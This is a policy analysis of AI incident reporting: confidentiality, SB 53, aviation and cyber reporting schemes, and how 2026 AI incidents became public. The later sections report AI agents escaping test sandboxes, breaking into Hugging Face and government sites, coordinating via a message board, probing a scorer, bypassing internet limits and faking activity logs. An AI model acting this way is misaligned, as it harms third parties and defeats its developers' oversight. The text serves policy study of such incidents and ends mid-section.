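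A crash narrative usually describes who hit whom, where, and what the vehicles were doing. Waymo published this and stayed in business, so it is hard to believe that every one of Tesla's narratives contained a valuable secret. In 2025, after *The Washington Post* sued for crash data, Tesla told the court that competitors could use the data to judge how well each version of its system performed. That may be true, but pedestrians and customers would like to know the same thing. A safety record can be commercially valuable to keep secret because it is bad, so a law that protects everything of commercial value will protect the worst records most strongly.

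The redacted crash data was still useful. Anyone could see the date, the city and whether someone was hurt, because companies couldn't claim those as confidential, and this let journalists count Tesla's crashes. Fixed public fields worked better than a free-text description that the company could withhold, and the same approach would suit AI incident reports.

Evidence from one industry is not enough to estimate how often AI developers would make similar claims. METR judged Anthropic's five redactions favourably, which is some evidence that AI developers may be more careful, but Anthropic volunteered for that review.

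### Forcing a company to speak

The First Amendment limits how far a government can force a company to publish even harmless information with no commercial value, especially when the information is closer to opinion than to fact.

A California law required large social media companies to report to the Attorney General on how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and the Attorney General would publish the reports. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that this requirement probably forced companies to express views on controversial subjects. The court applied strict scrutiny, a test that few laws survive, and California agreed in 2025 not to enforce those parts of the law.

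A developer could cite this decision against SB 53, arguing that its own assessment of catastrophic risk is also a contested opinion. California could reply that the developer is describing its own product and procedures in its own terms.

The first major test involving AI is a challenge to a different California law, AB 2013, which requires companies to publish a high-level summary of the data they used to train their models. Elon Musk's xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued in December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It argued that the law forced it to speak, took its trade secrets without payment, and was unconstitutionally vague.

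A federal judge refused to block the law in March 2026. The judge accepted that details of datasets could "hypothetically" be trade secrets, but found that xAI had described its secrets too abstractly (Chambers, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026). According to the marketing news site PPC Land, the company hadn't shown how its datasets or its methods of cleaning them differed from its competitors'. Legislators could write the same requirement into a redaction rule by requiring companies to tell an agency in confidence exactly what each redaction protects. On free speech, the judge applied intermediate scrutiny, which is easier for a law to survive than the strict scrutiny xAI wanted. The ruling denied xAI emergency relief without deciding whether the law was constitutional (Jones Walker, 2026).

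xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warned that a broad ruling on free speech could threaten SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, while a ruling on trade secrets or vagueness would probably do less damage to them. At the hearing on 18 November 2026, the judges seemed sceptical of xAI and cited the court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, as Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported. The court hadn't published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. Judges' questions are an unreliable guide to their rulings, but the hearing makes the worst outcome for transparency laws look less likely.

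### Models used inside the company

Internal use is the hardest case for publication, because companies have the most reasons to keep it private. Charnock and colleagues, of the research programme MATS, wrote 15 questions for developers to answer about models that do important work inside the company, including models they also sell.

| Subject | What developers would disclose | Risks the researchers weigh | Their remedies |
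|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones and how far they exceed them; scores on public tests of AI research ability; their share of the company's internal computing | Competitors learn the company's strategy or speed up their own research; testing is a burden | A short delay; simplified figures; raw figures for regulators |
| Use | The models' tasks; how long they work without human steering; how much of their work on training pipelines human experts review | Competitors learn how the company works; the public or regulators object | A public summary; details for trusted third parties |
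| Safeguards | What they are; how the company tries to break them; results of misalignment tests | Attackers or misaligned models learn to evade them; the company looks careless | Redacted public documents; full documents sent through secure channels, as in other industries' audits |
| Governance | Forbidden uses; rules for staff; which behaviours the company watches for and how it would respond; how often it reviews its practices; who has access | The company looks careless, or avoids examining itself closely | A public summary; confidential outside reviews |

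Few of the answers would help an attacker, and those that would are mostly details of safeguards, attempts to break them, and monitoring. A list of staff with access could also help a spy, but the researchers ask only for approximate numbers and seniority. Most of the other risks are commercial or reputational. The researchers acknowledge that confidential reporting can limit public embarrassment but can't stop a regulator from being alarmed. This gives companies a reason to dislike the questions, but it doesn't justify keeping the answers secret.

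The researchers would start with four questions: how much more capable the internal models are than public ones, what safeguards they have, which worrying behaviours the company monitors and what it would do about them, and how much human experts review changes to the training pipeline. Answers to the second and third would be the most dangerous to publish in detail, but a company can say that it monitors its coding agents and suspends them after certain kinds of behaviour without publishing the rules that trigger an alarm.

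Anthropic has already answered part of the first question for its unreleased Model 2. It said the model was "somewhat more capable" than Mythos 5 and scored about 1.5 points higher on Anthropic's capability index. It also admitted that it was less confident in its risk assessment than before because, as Axios reported, its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. This gives the public important information about how well the company understands its model, and it is hard to see how an attacker could use it.

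It is harder to decide whether to publish the computing figures. A sudden rise in the share of computing power a company uses internally could show that AI was automating more of its research, which voters and legislators would want to know. Publishing that could also push competitors to do the same. Charnock and colleagues therefore suggest publishing simplified figures and giving the raw ones to regulators or to outsiders who have signed confidentiality agreements. If California adopts the November report's proposal on computing power, it will have to decide how much detail to publish.

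The researchers want a report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. They leave developers to decide which answers to publish until the risks are clearer, which gives the most latitude to companies with something to hide. They also accept that outsiders can't easily verify a report without access to the models. They suggest that companies redact and publish material from the summaries they already file with the state under SB 53, so companies wouldn't have to write the reports from scratch. The July 2025 version of that law would have required something similar.

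## Whether confidentiality makes companies report more

Supporters of confidential filing expect companies to hide fewer incidents if their reports stay private. Simple arithmetic shows why that might be true, and there is some evidence for it from aviation and cybersecurity.

### The arithmetic of hiding an incident

Suppose a frontier developer discovers an incident that no outsider knows about. If the company hides it, outsiders find out with probability p, and the company then pays a fine, F, and loses $300 million as customers and investors leave. F is $1 million, California's maximum for one violation, and the $300 million is illustrative. Hiding the incident therefore costs the company an average of p × (F + $300 million).

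Reporting the incident publicly costs $200 million, because some customers leave even if the company is honest. Reporting it confidentially costs $5 million, mostly for lawyers and staff time. A company that cares only about money will report if that costs less than hiding the incident. It will report publicly only if p × $301 million is more than $200 million, so p must exceed about 0.66.

| Type of report | Cost of reporting | The company reports if p exceeds |
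|---|---|---|
| Public | $200 million | about 0.66 |
| Confidential | $5 million | about 0.017 |
| Confidential, but one report in ten leaks | $25 million | about 0.083 |

The last row assumes that a leak costs the company as much as a public report would, so a one-in-ten chance of a leak adds $20 million.

If p is 0.2, hiding the incident costs the company about $60 million on average. The company would hide it under a public rule. Under a confidential rule, the company would report it unless it expected more than about 28% of confidential reports to leak. To make the company report in public, the state would need a fine of $700 million. The European Union's maximum fine of 3% of turnover could reach that amount for a company with a turnover above about $23 billion.

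With the same figures, the confidential rule leads the company to file more reports but gives it less reason to spend money on preventing the next incident. With p at 0.2, an incident costs the company about $60 million under the public rule and $5 million under the confidential one.

The calculation leaves out several factors. Managers may report because they think it is right or because they need help. A hidden incident may get worse. A confidential report could cost far more than $5 million if the agency opens an investigation. The probability of discovery also varies, since employees can talk and harm to outsiders is hard to conceal. AI developers themselves disclosed several incidents in 2026, which suggests either that they thought discovery was likely or that publicity costs less than the example assumes. The calculation also does not account for what reports contain, and a company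 can file on time and say very little.

### Pilots who report their own mistakes

Aviation has the longest experience of confidential reporting. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United told its own pilots, but nobody had a system for telling pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

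The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started its own reporting programme in 1975. Most aviation organisations opposed it because they didn't trust the FAA, according to *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980). Many pilots and controllers believed that the agency had manipulated or left out data from an earlier study of near collisions. The FAA then turned to NASA because it was a research organisation that couldn't regulate or punish anyone, according to *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*.

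NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in April 1976. Anyone, including pilots, controllers and mechanics, can send it a report. Each report has a detachable strip with the reporter's name, so that NASA's analysts can phone with questions. They then return the strip to the reporter as proof of filing, remove other identifying details and destroy the original report. NASA passes on the reporter's identity only if the report concerns a crime or an accident.

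A report also protects a pilot who has broken a rule. If the FAA learns of the violation in some other way, it can still record it, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend their licence. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* lists the conditions. The violation must be inadvertent, must not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and must be the first that the FAA has found in five years. The pilot must also send the report within ten days. A pilot who meets these conditions benefits from reporting even if the violation is very unlikely to be discovered, because a few minutes' work removes the threat of a suspension.

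The number of reports rose about tenfold when NASA replaced the FAA as the recipient, according to testimony that Eisenbraun cites. The witnesses represented groups whose members benefited from the immunity, however, and other things changed at the same time. The major organisations agreed to recommend the system to their members, and the FAA agreed to keep airline names and aircraft makes out of the database. The FAA seems to have offered to waive punishment in its own failed programme too. If so, immunity alone wasn't enough, and people also needed to trust whoever received the report.

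Some evidence suggests that immunity matters as well. From 1968 to 1971, the FAA ran a scheme for reporting near misses between aircraft. After about a year it withdrew the immunity, the number of reports fell sharply, and it abandoned the scheme. This is a cleaner comparison than the tenfold rise, though both come from the same testimony.

Immunity also stopped the FAA from pursuing some cases against pilots. In 1979 the FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, proposed ending it, saying it had blocked 116 cases against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, while the agency completed 324. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have broken a rule. Bond also thought most of the reports were useless to the FAA, because they were often nearly a year old, nobody could verify them, and the agency already knew about most of the problems. Congressman John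 Burton, whose subcommittee oversaw the FAA, replied that about 28% of the blocked cases had failed because the agency didn't ask NASA in time whether anyone had filed a report.

Before 1979, one report to the US Aviation Safety Reporting System protected everyone involved in an incident. A compromise that year limited protection to the person who filed the report, and only if the FAA hadn't already found them in violation. Critics had feared that weaker immunity would discourage reporting, but reports grew from about 5,000 a year in the late 1970s to 106,087 in 2023. More flying and online forms may explain much of the growth. Still, blanket immunity wasn't essential, which is useful for legislators who want both frank reports and the power to punish. Some people would report without any immunity, since about 42% of reports don't involve a broken rule, according to AOPA, an association of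 pilots and aircraft owners.

ASRS keeps reporters' identities confidential but publishes much of what they report. It runs a public searchable database, issues a monthly newsletter, and alerts people who can fix a hazard. In its first quarter, it received 1,464 reports and sent out 130 alerts, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*. In one early case, controllers cleared a pilot approaching Las Vegas at night to descend to 3,500 feet. He had to ask at least three times before they told him that the minimum safe altitude was 4,800 feet. It was the second such report, so NASA gave the FAA the kind of warning that TWA's pilots never got, and the FAA changed its procedures.

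People choose whether to report to NASA's aviation reporting system, so a rise in reports could mean that flying has become more dangerous or that pilots have become more willing to report. According to the reference article *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, people often mistake the reports for a statistically valid sample. Only selected reports are fully analyzed and added to the public database. NASA destroys the originals, so later investigators can't go back to them. The program also has no power to fix problems itself and depends on the FAA and others to act.

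### Companies that report cyberattacks

Cybersecurity is closer to AI because companies do the reporting, and the United States has both a public scheme and a confidential one. Since December 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, has required listed companies to disclose "material" cybersecurity incidents, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important, in a public filing. A company must file within four business days of deciding that an incident is material, so a slow decision delays the disclosure.

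*Grounded Event Extraction from SEC 8-K Filings with a Fine-Grained Taxonomy* (2026) used a language model to label the events in 292,984 Form 8-K filings, which companies use to announce important news. It found 309 filings about cybersecurity incidents since 2022, but only 48 used the item that the SEC created for such incidents. Even after that item took effect, companies disclosed about two thirds of the incidents under other items, mostly a voluntary one called "Other Events".

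Companies that use the voluntary item aren't necessarily being evasive, because they may want to announce an attack before they know how bad it is. But the item also lets them admit to an attack without conceding that it was material. The labels contain some errors, and filings leave out the attacks that companies kept to themselves, so the figures show that companies do disclose attacks in public, but not what share of them.

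Block (2025), in *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents*, tried to measure what disclosure costs companies. He compared share prices on the day before each filing with prices five trading days after, using 54 filings that 36 companies had made under the new item by November 2025. Prices fell by 3.07% on average. Shares of companies worth less than $2 billion fell by an average of 7.49%, while those of larger companies rose by 0.43%. The sample is small, Block didn't subtract market-wide movements, and investors may have been reacting to the attack rather than to its disclosure.

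A fall of 7.49% costs the shareholders of a $2 billion company about $150 million, not far from the $200 million in the example. But most frontier developers are much larger, and Block found no fall at larger companies. If publicity cost a developer only $50 million, it would report in public whenever p exceeded about 0.17, and confidentiality would make much less difference. Publicity might still cost a developer more than it costs a hacked company, because customers may see the hacked company as a victim, whereas a report that a developer lost control of its model is about the product they are buying.

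Financial companies dislike the public rule. In January 2026, SEC chair Paul Atkins asked for ideas on how to stop requiring companies to disclose immaterial information (*Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*). In SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S K* (2026), several industry associations argue, according to a summary on freewritings.law, that the four-day deadline makes companies publish during an attack, which takes staff away from containing it. They also say that companies describe their security processes in similar boilerplate that tells investors little but could still help attackers. The associations have an interest in disclosing less, but their objection to the deadline would also apply to AI, for instance if thieves were still copying a model's weights.

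The confidential scheme comes from the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). It requires companies in fields such as energy, health care and finance to report substantial attacks to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They will have 72 hours to report an attack once they reasonably believe it has happened, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. CISA will use the reports to help victims, spot trends and warn others, according to Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026).

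CIRCIA exempts companies' cyberattack reports from public-records requests and generally keeps them out of court. It also generally stops regulators from punishing a company based on information they got solely from its report. But the protection covers only the report, so a victim of the attack can still prove the underlying facts with other evidence. If CISA believes that a company has failed to report an attack, it can demand information and issue a subpoena.

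No company has had to file such a report yet. CISA missed the legal deadline of October 2025, then its own targets of May and September 2026. It sent the final rule to the White House on 1 October, and the review was still under way on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White House Review* (2026). The rule is expected to take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). Until then, private companies report to CISA voluntarily.

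Nobody can yet say whether the confidential scheme will uncover more incidents than the public one. Listed companies that CIRCIA covers will have to comply with both schemes, as Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* notes. If CISA publishes enough figures, researchers could see how many attacks companies report to the government but don't disclose to investors.

Companies have objected to reporting requirements even when the reports are confidential. According to Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity On Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), many commented that CISA's proposal would flood the agency with minor reports and collect sensitive information from victims. They evidently don't consider a private report nearly free, which is a reason to doubt the example's $5 million.

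### Anonymity among a few companies

The evidence from aviation is good enough to conclude that people report more when they trust the recipient and don't expect punishment. It supports keeping the contents of AI companies' reports secret much more weakly, because ASRS, aviation's reporting system, publishes the contents of many reports without the names. SB 53 keeps the contents and the names from the public, apart from an annual summary.

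NASA can publish so much because each pilot is one of a very large number. If there were eight frontier developers, a reader could identify the one behind an anonymous report from three yes-or-no facts that each rule out half the remaining companies, such as whether the company lets people download its models. Picking out one of the 106,087 reports NASA received in 2023 would take about 17 such facts. A rival developer would need even less information, since it knows the incident wasn't its own.

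Removing more detail from AI reports helps less than it does in aviation. An account of a confusing instruction near Las Vegas is useful without the airline's name or the make of aircraft. An AI incident may depend on how one company trained one model, so an account without those details could teach other developers very little. If the agency leaves the details in, readers will probably guess the company, and the anonymised report could harm it almost as much as a report that named it. If the agency publishes nothing, other developers may be as badly informed as TWA's pilots were in 1974.

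A government could make this choice less stark by collecting reports of near misses as well as disasters. If each of the eight companies reported 50 near misses a year, readers who identified the company behind one report would learn little, because its rivals would have filed similar ones. California would first have to widen its definition of a critical safety incident. An agency could also warn other developers privately before publishing anything, much as NASA sends alerts to whoever can fix a hazard. But some companies may fear their competitors more than the public, and a private warning wouldn't help them.

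Immunity from fines would also be worth much less to an AI company than to a pilot. SB 53 doesn't offer it, and a waiver would save a developer at most $1 million per violation, while the loss of reputation in the example is $300 million. A company would value a safe harbour from lawsuits more. CIRCIA's version is a good compromise, because it protects the report but still lets victims prove the facts with other evidence.

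The closest equivalent to ASRS would take reports from AI developers' employees rather than from the companies. An engineer, like a pilot, may know about a mistake that nobody else has noticed and may fear losing a job over it. But if only a dozen people knew about an incident, their employer could probably guess who had reported it, so employees would need protection from retaliation as well as anonymity.

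Hidden incidents are easier to find when there are so few companies. CISA estimated that its proposed rule would cover about 316,000 organisations, too many for it to inspect, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). An agency with enough experts and the legal power could visit eight developers every few months, read their incident logs and interview their engineers. With the example's figures, if the visits raised the chance of discovery to one in ten, companies would file confidential reports even if one report in ten leaked. They still wouldn't report publicly unless the chance of discovery reached about two in three.

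## How the AI incidents of 2026 became known

Several times in 2026, AI models that a company was testing or training broke into or interfered with other organisations' computer systems, apparently without anyone at the company intending it. These incidents are some of the best evidence so far on who notices such events and who hears about them. The table covers six of them, with a dash where the news reports and company statements used for the table don't give a date.

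| Case | When it happened | When the developer knew | When an authority knew | When the public knew, and from whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July, with warning signs from May | By 16 July, from Hugging Face | 16 July, from Hugging Face; OpenAI's role on 21 July, from OpenAI |
| Anthropic models and three organisations | From April | Late July | – | 30 July, from Anthropic |
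| OpenAI agents and a German website | May | – | – | September, from Reuters |
| OpenAI models and Australian government websites | June | – | – | By 16 November, when California sued OpenAI |
| Anthropic agents and the US visa application form | May–August | – | By 17 October | By 17 October, from *The New York Times* |
| An OpenAI agent and an outside chatbot | 20 September | Within minutes | – | By 25 September, from OpenAI |

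### Two companies with half the story each

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets that other people upload. It announced in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure. The company had detected the attack itself, reconstructed it from more than 17,000 recorded events and told law enforcement. It didn't know which model had carried out the attack.

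OpenAI didn't know of its role at first either. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as an ordinary customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems. On 20 July, staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because the attacker had used them, and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. OpenAI announced its role the next day.

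The two companies therefore solved the case by privately comparing their evidence. A confidential report to a state agency would have helped only if the agency had evidence from both companies and someone there noticed the match.

OpenAI's announcement is weak evidence that companies confess without pressure. By 20 July, Hugging Face had the name of an OpenAI server in its records and knew that OpenAI held the stolen credentials. The probability of discovery, as used in the earlier calculation about hiding an incident, was therefore close to one, and a company in that position would announce its role even if publicity were very harmful to it.

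### What OpenAI's staff had already seen

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed and failed to act on several warning signs before it linked the Hugging Face attack to its agents on 20 July. OpenAI's own report gives the dates of these signs. If a law had required OpenAI to report each sign, the deadlines would have been as follows under California's current 15-day limit and the 48-hour limit that the Governor's November report recommends.

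| What staff saw | Date | Deadline at 48 hours | Deadline at 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission | About 26 May | About 28 May | About 10 June |
| An alert about agents probing the research network, which staff traced to a test and didn't think required stopping it | 27 June | 29 June | 12 July |
| Agents' administrator-level control of an internal server | 5 July | 7 July | 20 July |

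The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. By then the state would have received three reports under a 48-hour reporting limit, or one under a 15-day limit. An official who read the third report might have asked why OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

The calculation overstates how much the law would have helped, however. California's definition of a critical safety incident probably covers none of these signs. The employees who saw them would also have had to recognise them as reportable, and OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know that agents were using a message board or understand why it mattered. OES, with two positions proposed for this work, might not have known what to ask.

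Publishing the signs at once could have done harm. The agents had exploited a flaw in a commercial software product, and on 6 July OpenAI privately told the vendor so that it could fix the flaw before attackers learned of it. That was sensible, but it didn't prevent the breach, because the agents later found a different flaw. OpenAI could still have said publicly that its agents had reached the internet without permission. Hugging Face might then have been more suspicious of OpenAI when it found the intruder.

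The public learned about the incident in stages. OpenAI's announcement on 21 July described the escape and the attack. The message board became public on 5 August, when OpenAI gave a talk at Black Hat, a security conference. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) used a video of the talk to put the events in order. The full list of warning signs came out on 26 August, more than five weeks after the first announcement. If OpenAI had been required to make only one short statement, readers might have concluded that the escape came without warning.

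### Outside reviewers and the questions they agreed not to ask

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, to study how its agents had behaved. The two groups published a 91-page analysis on the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

The reviewers could read the agents' messages to one another, so they added facts that Hugging Face couldn't have known. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026).

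METR also judged that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how their test's scorer worked, and it questioned the popular explanation that they attacked to steal the answers. This matters for preventing another attack, because locking up the answers wouldn't stop an agent that was studying the scorer. Neither the victim nor a journalist could have settled the agents' motive from outside.

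OpenAI limited what the reviewers could examine. Fortune reported that the review covered 7 to 13 July, while Mission Local reported 26 June to 13 July. Either way, it left out the signs in May and everything the company did after the attack ended. According to Mission Local, the reviewers also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how serious its security failures were, or how well it had investigated and fixed them. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI praised their work but noted that it hardly touched on the company's organisational failures.

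The most embarrassing facts about OpenAI's conduct came from OpenAI itself, because the independent reviewers had agreed not to look for them. Readers can't tell what the reviewers would have found with a wider scope. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with companies so that the companies keep working with them, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

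### One announcement leads to others

Anthropic began searching its test records two days after OpenAI's announcement. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April. A malicious software package that one of the models published had run on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Meta disclosed a similar escape around the same time, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

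Shortly before these disclosures, KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* warned that the silence of other developers, including Meta, didn't prove they had nothing to report.

The best argument for public disclosure to come out of the 2026 incidents is that OpenAI's announcement apparently led Anthropic to check its records and find its earliest incident. No reporting duty could have revealed that incident until something made Anthropic look. If OpenAI had filed a confidential report instead, Anthropic would have learned nothing from it unless the agency had warned other developers, which SB 53 doesn't require OES to do. But Hugging Face had already announced that an unknown AI system had attacked it, so Anthropic might have checked its records anyway.

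Publicity also brought in people whom no agency would have thought to consult. Arnold and Llerena (2026) observed in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that outside experts, academics and employees of rival companies had asked many of the most useful questions in the first few days. They asked whether the test environment was hard to escape from, whether the developer had put unusual pressure on the models, and whether similar incidents had happened before. OpenAI's report in August answered the last question in detail. A company can ignore questions from strangers on the internet more easily than the same questions repeated by journalists and legislators.

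### Cases that journalists and officials brought out

Companies were not always the first to disclose an incident. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May in which autonomous agents had hijacked a German website, according to Mission Local. OpenAI had published its long report on the Hugging Face breach in the meantime.

Journalists also helped make the American visa case public. According to MeriTalk (2026), *The New York Times* reported that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said on 17 October that the government had "immediately" told Anthropic to help the affected organisations fix their systems and was considering mandatory reporting. His account doesn't establish whether the government found out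 from Anthropic or some other way.

The twenty unfinished forms did far less damage than the attack on Hugging Face, but the case matters because the victim was a government department and the agents kept getting through for months. An official processing visas would probably have assumed that a person had given up halfway through a form. Some incidents leave traces that only the developer can recognise, so a government can't always rely on its own staff to notice what an AI system has done to it.

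California alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Even if SB 53 had covered the incident, it would have been little help to Australia, because it doesn't require OES to warn foreign victims. OpenAI could tell Australian officials directly, and a prompt warning would protect them better than a filing with OES.

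IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reported that, according to the state's complaint, by November OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, but had privately told California's Attorney General of more than 80. If so, the public had heard of at most about a third. The private total was also higher than outside researchers had found, as NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) noted. No court has tested the claim, not all the incidents were successful attacks, and some may have been trivial. OpenAI says that every major AI company has identified the same problem.

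Supporters of confidential reporting could cite these numbers as evidence that companies tell officials more than they tell the public. That evidence would support a promise of secrecy only if OpenAI gave the larger number because it felt safe doing so. It may instead have felt pressured, since the Attorney General was investigating it and his office served it with an investigative subpoena in October. He also accuses the company of stonewalling that investigation. The public learned the larger number because the state put it in a lawsuit.

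OpenAI reacted much faster to the incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) shows that OpenAI had published an account within days. According to California's complaint, OpenAI detected the behaviour within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in.

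### Did any of them count under California's law?

The six cases probably do not qualify as critical safety incidents, although the Hugging Face breach is arguable. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, and the accounts of these cases include no injuries or damage on the scale of a catastrophe. The fourth, a model deceiving its developer, counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

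Arnold and Llerena applied these conditions to the Hugging Face breach in July. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but couldn't tell from the public reports whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The exception for tests covers only those meant to bring out deception, although KQED described the law as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. The exception arguably didn't apply, since OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking ability and hadn't planned an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena found the last condition hardest to meet, because the breach caused limited financial loss and no injuries, and was far from a catastrophe.

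The evidence of deception grew stronger in August. According to Mission Local, the later reports described agents faking parts of their own activity logs. OpenAI also called the incident the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation, and described their abilities as "a critical shift in the security landscape". These statements will make it harder for OpenAI to argue that the incident revealed no increase in risk, though it could still reply that breaking into a website is very different from killing 50 people.

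On 10 August, before the August reports came out, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's OES, told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. An OES spokesperson later added that SB 53 isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Mission Local also reported that the law didn't cover Anthropic's and Meta's incidents or the one involving the German website.

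If the Hugging Face breach had counted as a reportable incident, SB 53 would have added little to what the public already knew. The 15-day reporting period would have started on 20 July and ended on 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI's own announcement. The brief report that the law requires wouldn't have had to mention the signs in May. Arnold and Llerena also object that a company may need to investigate to find out whether a model deceived it, though one purpose of reporting is to start that investigation.

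OpenAI has asked California to require developers to monitor models in training and testing for behaviour that could break through another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The Hugging Face attack would qualify. In the passage Engadget quotes, OpenAI doesn't say whether a developer would have to tell OES, the victim or the public what it found. Governor Newsom asked officials in a September order how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*.

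### Whether anyone filed with the state

Snow's statement means that OES didn't think OpenAI had to file a report. It doesn't show whether OpenAI filed one anyway, or whether any other company has. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Ordinary citizens are even less likely to find out, because OES can refuse their requests for the reports.

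The first real clue should come in 2027, when OES publishes its first anonymised annual summary. A count of zero for 2026 would show that OES had reviewed no developer's report on any of these incidents. A count of three would be much less useful, because readers couldn't tell whether these were cases they already knew about or worse ones that had not been made public.

Until then, the six cases can't show whether companies report more in confidence. They are a biased sample because they exclude any incident known only to a company and an agency. The confidential channel also hasn't been properly tested, since California's definition probably left out all six. If the law had required companies to report every unauthorised break-in confidentially, OES might have received dozens of reports, or companies might have found reasons not to file.

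The cases are better evidence about public disclosure than about confidential reporting. They show that a company can publish a detailed account of a serious failure within about six weeks, and that doing so can prompt rivals to search their own records. They also suggest that voluntary publication leaves a lot out. California could test this better by requiring reports of all loss-of-control incidents and publishing the number each year. Comparing that number with the incidents companies had announced would show how many they had not.

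## What a government can do to a company whose secrets it holds

Officials who receive a confidential report learn something about a company that its customers and investors don't know, and they could use it to get something else from the company. Suppose a developer reports that one of its models hid its actions from the company's monitors, and that publicity would cost the company $200 million, as in the earlier example of a hidden incident. An official who wants an unrestricted version of the model for the army hints that the report might leak. If the company thinks there is an even chance that he means it, refusing would cost it $100 million on average, and a company that cares only about money will hand over the model if that costs less. The official can no longer make this threat once the public knows about the incident.

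Officials could also use less visible methods, such as opening an investigation or letting one lapse, or withholding a contract or an export licence. Outsiders might see only that an inquiry ended and that the company signed an agreement with the army a month later. The company may have done nothing wrong and the timing may be a coincidence, but without the confidential report, outsiders could not tell whether officials had enforced the law or extorted the company.

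This worry combines three claims that need separate evidence: that the state can hurt a developer, that knowing the developer's secrets makes the state's threats more effective, and that officials have used secrets in this way. The events of 2026 leave little doubt that the American government can hurt a developer badly, but they are much weaker evidence that secrets make its threats more effective. There is no publicly known case of an official using an AI company's confidential safety report as a threat, though a successful threat might never become public.

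| Means of pressure | Does it depend on secret information? | Examples from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat to release a damaging fact | Yes, and it fails once the fact is public | No known case |
| Investigation or lawsuit | No, but secrets may show officials where to look | California's suit against OpenAI; the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry |
| Exclusion from government work | No | The Pentagon and Anthropic |
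| Export restrictions | No, but secrets may supply a reason | The June order on Claude Fable 5 |
| Order to supply the government | No, but officials must know that the model is worth having | The Pentagon's threat to Anthropic in February |

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

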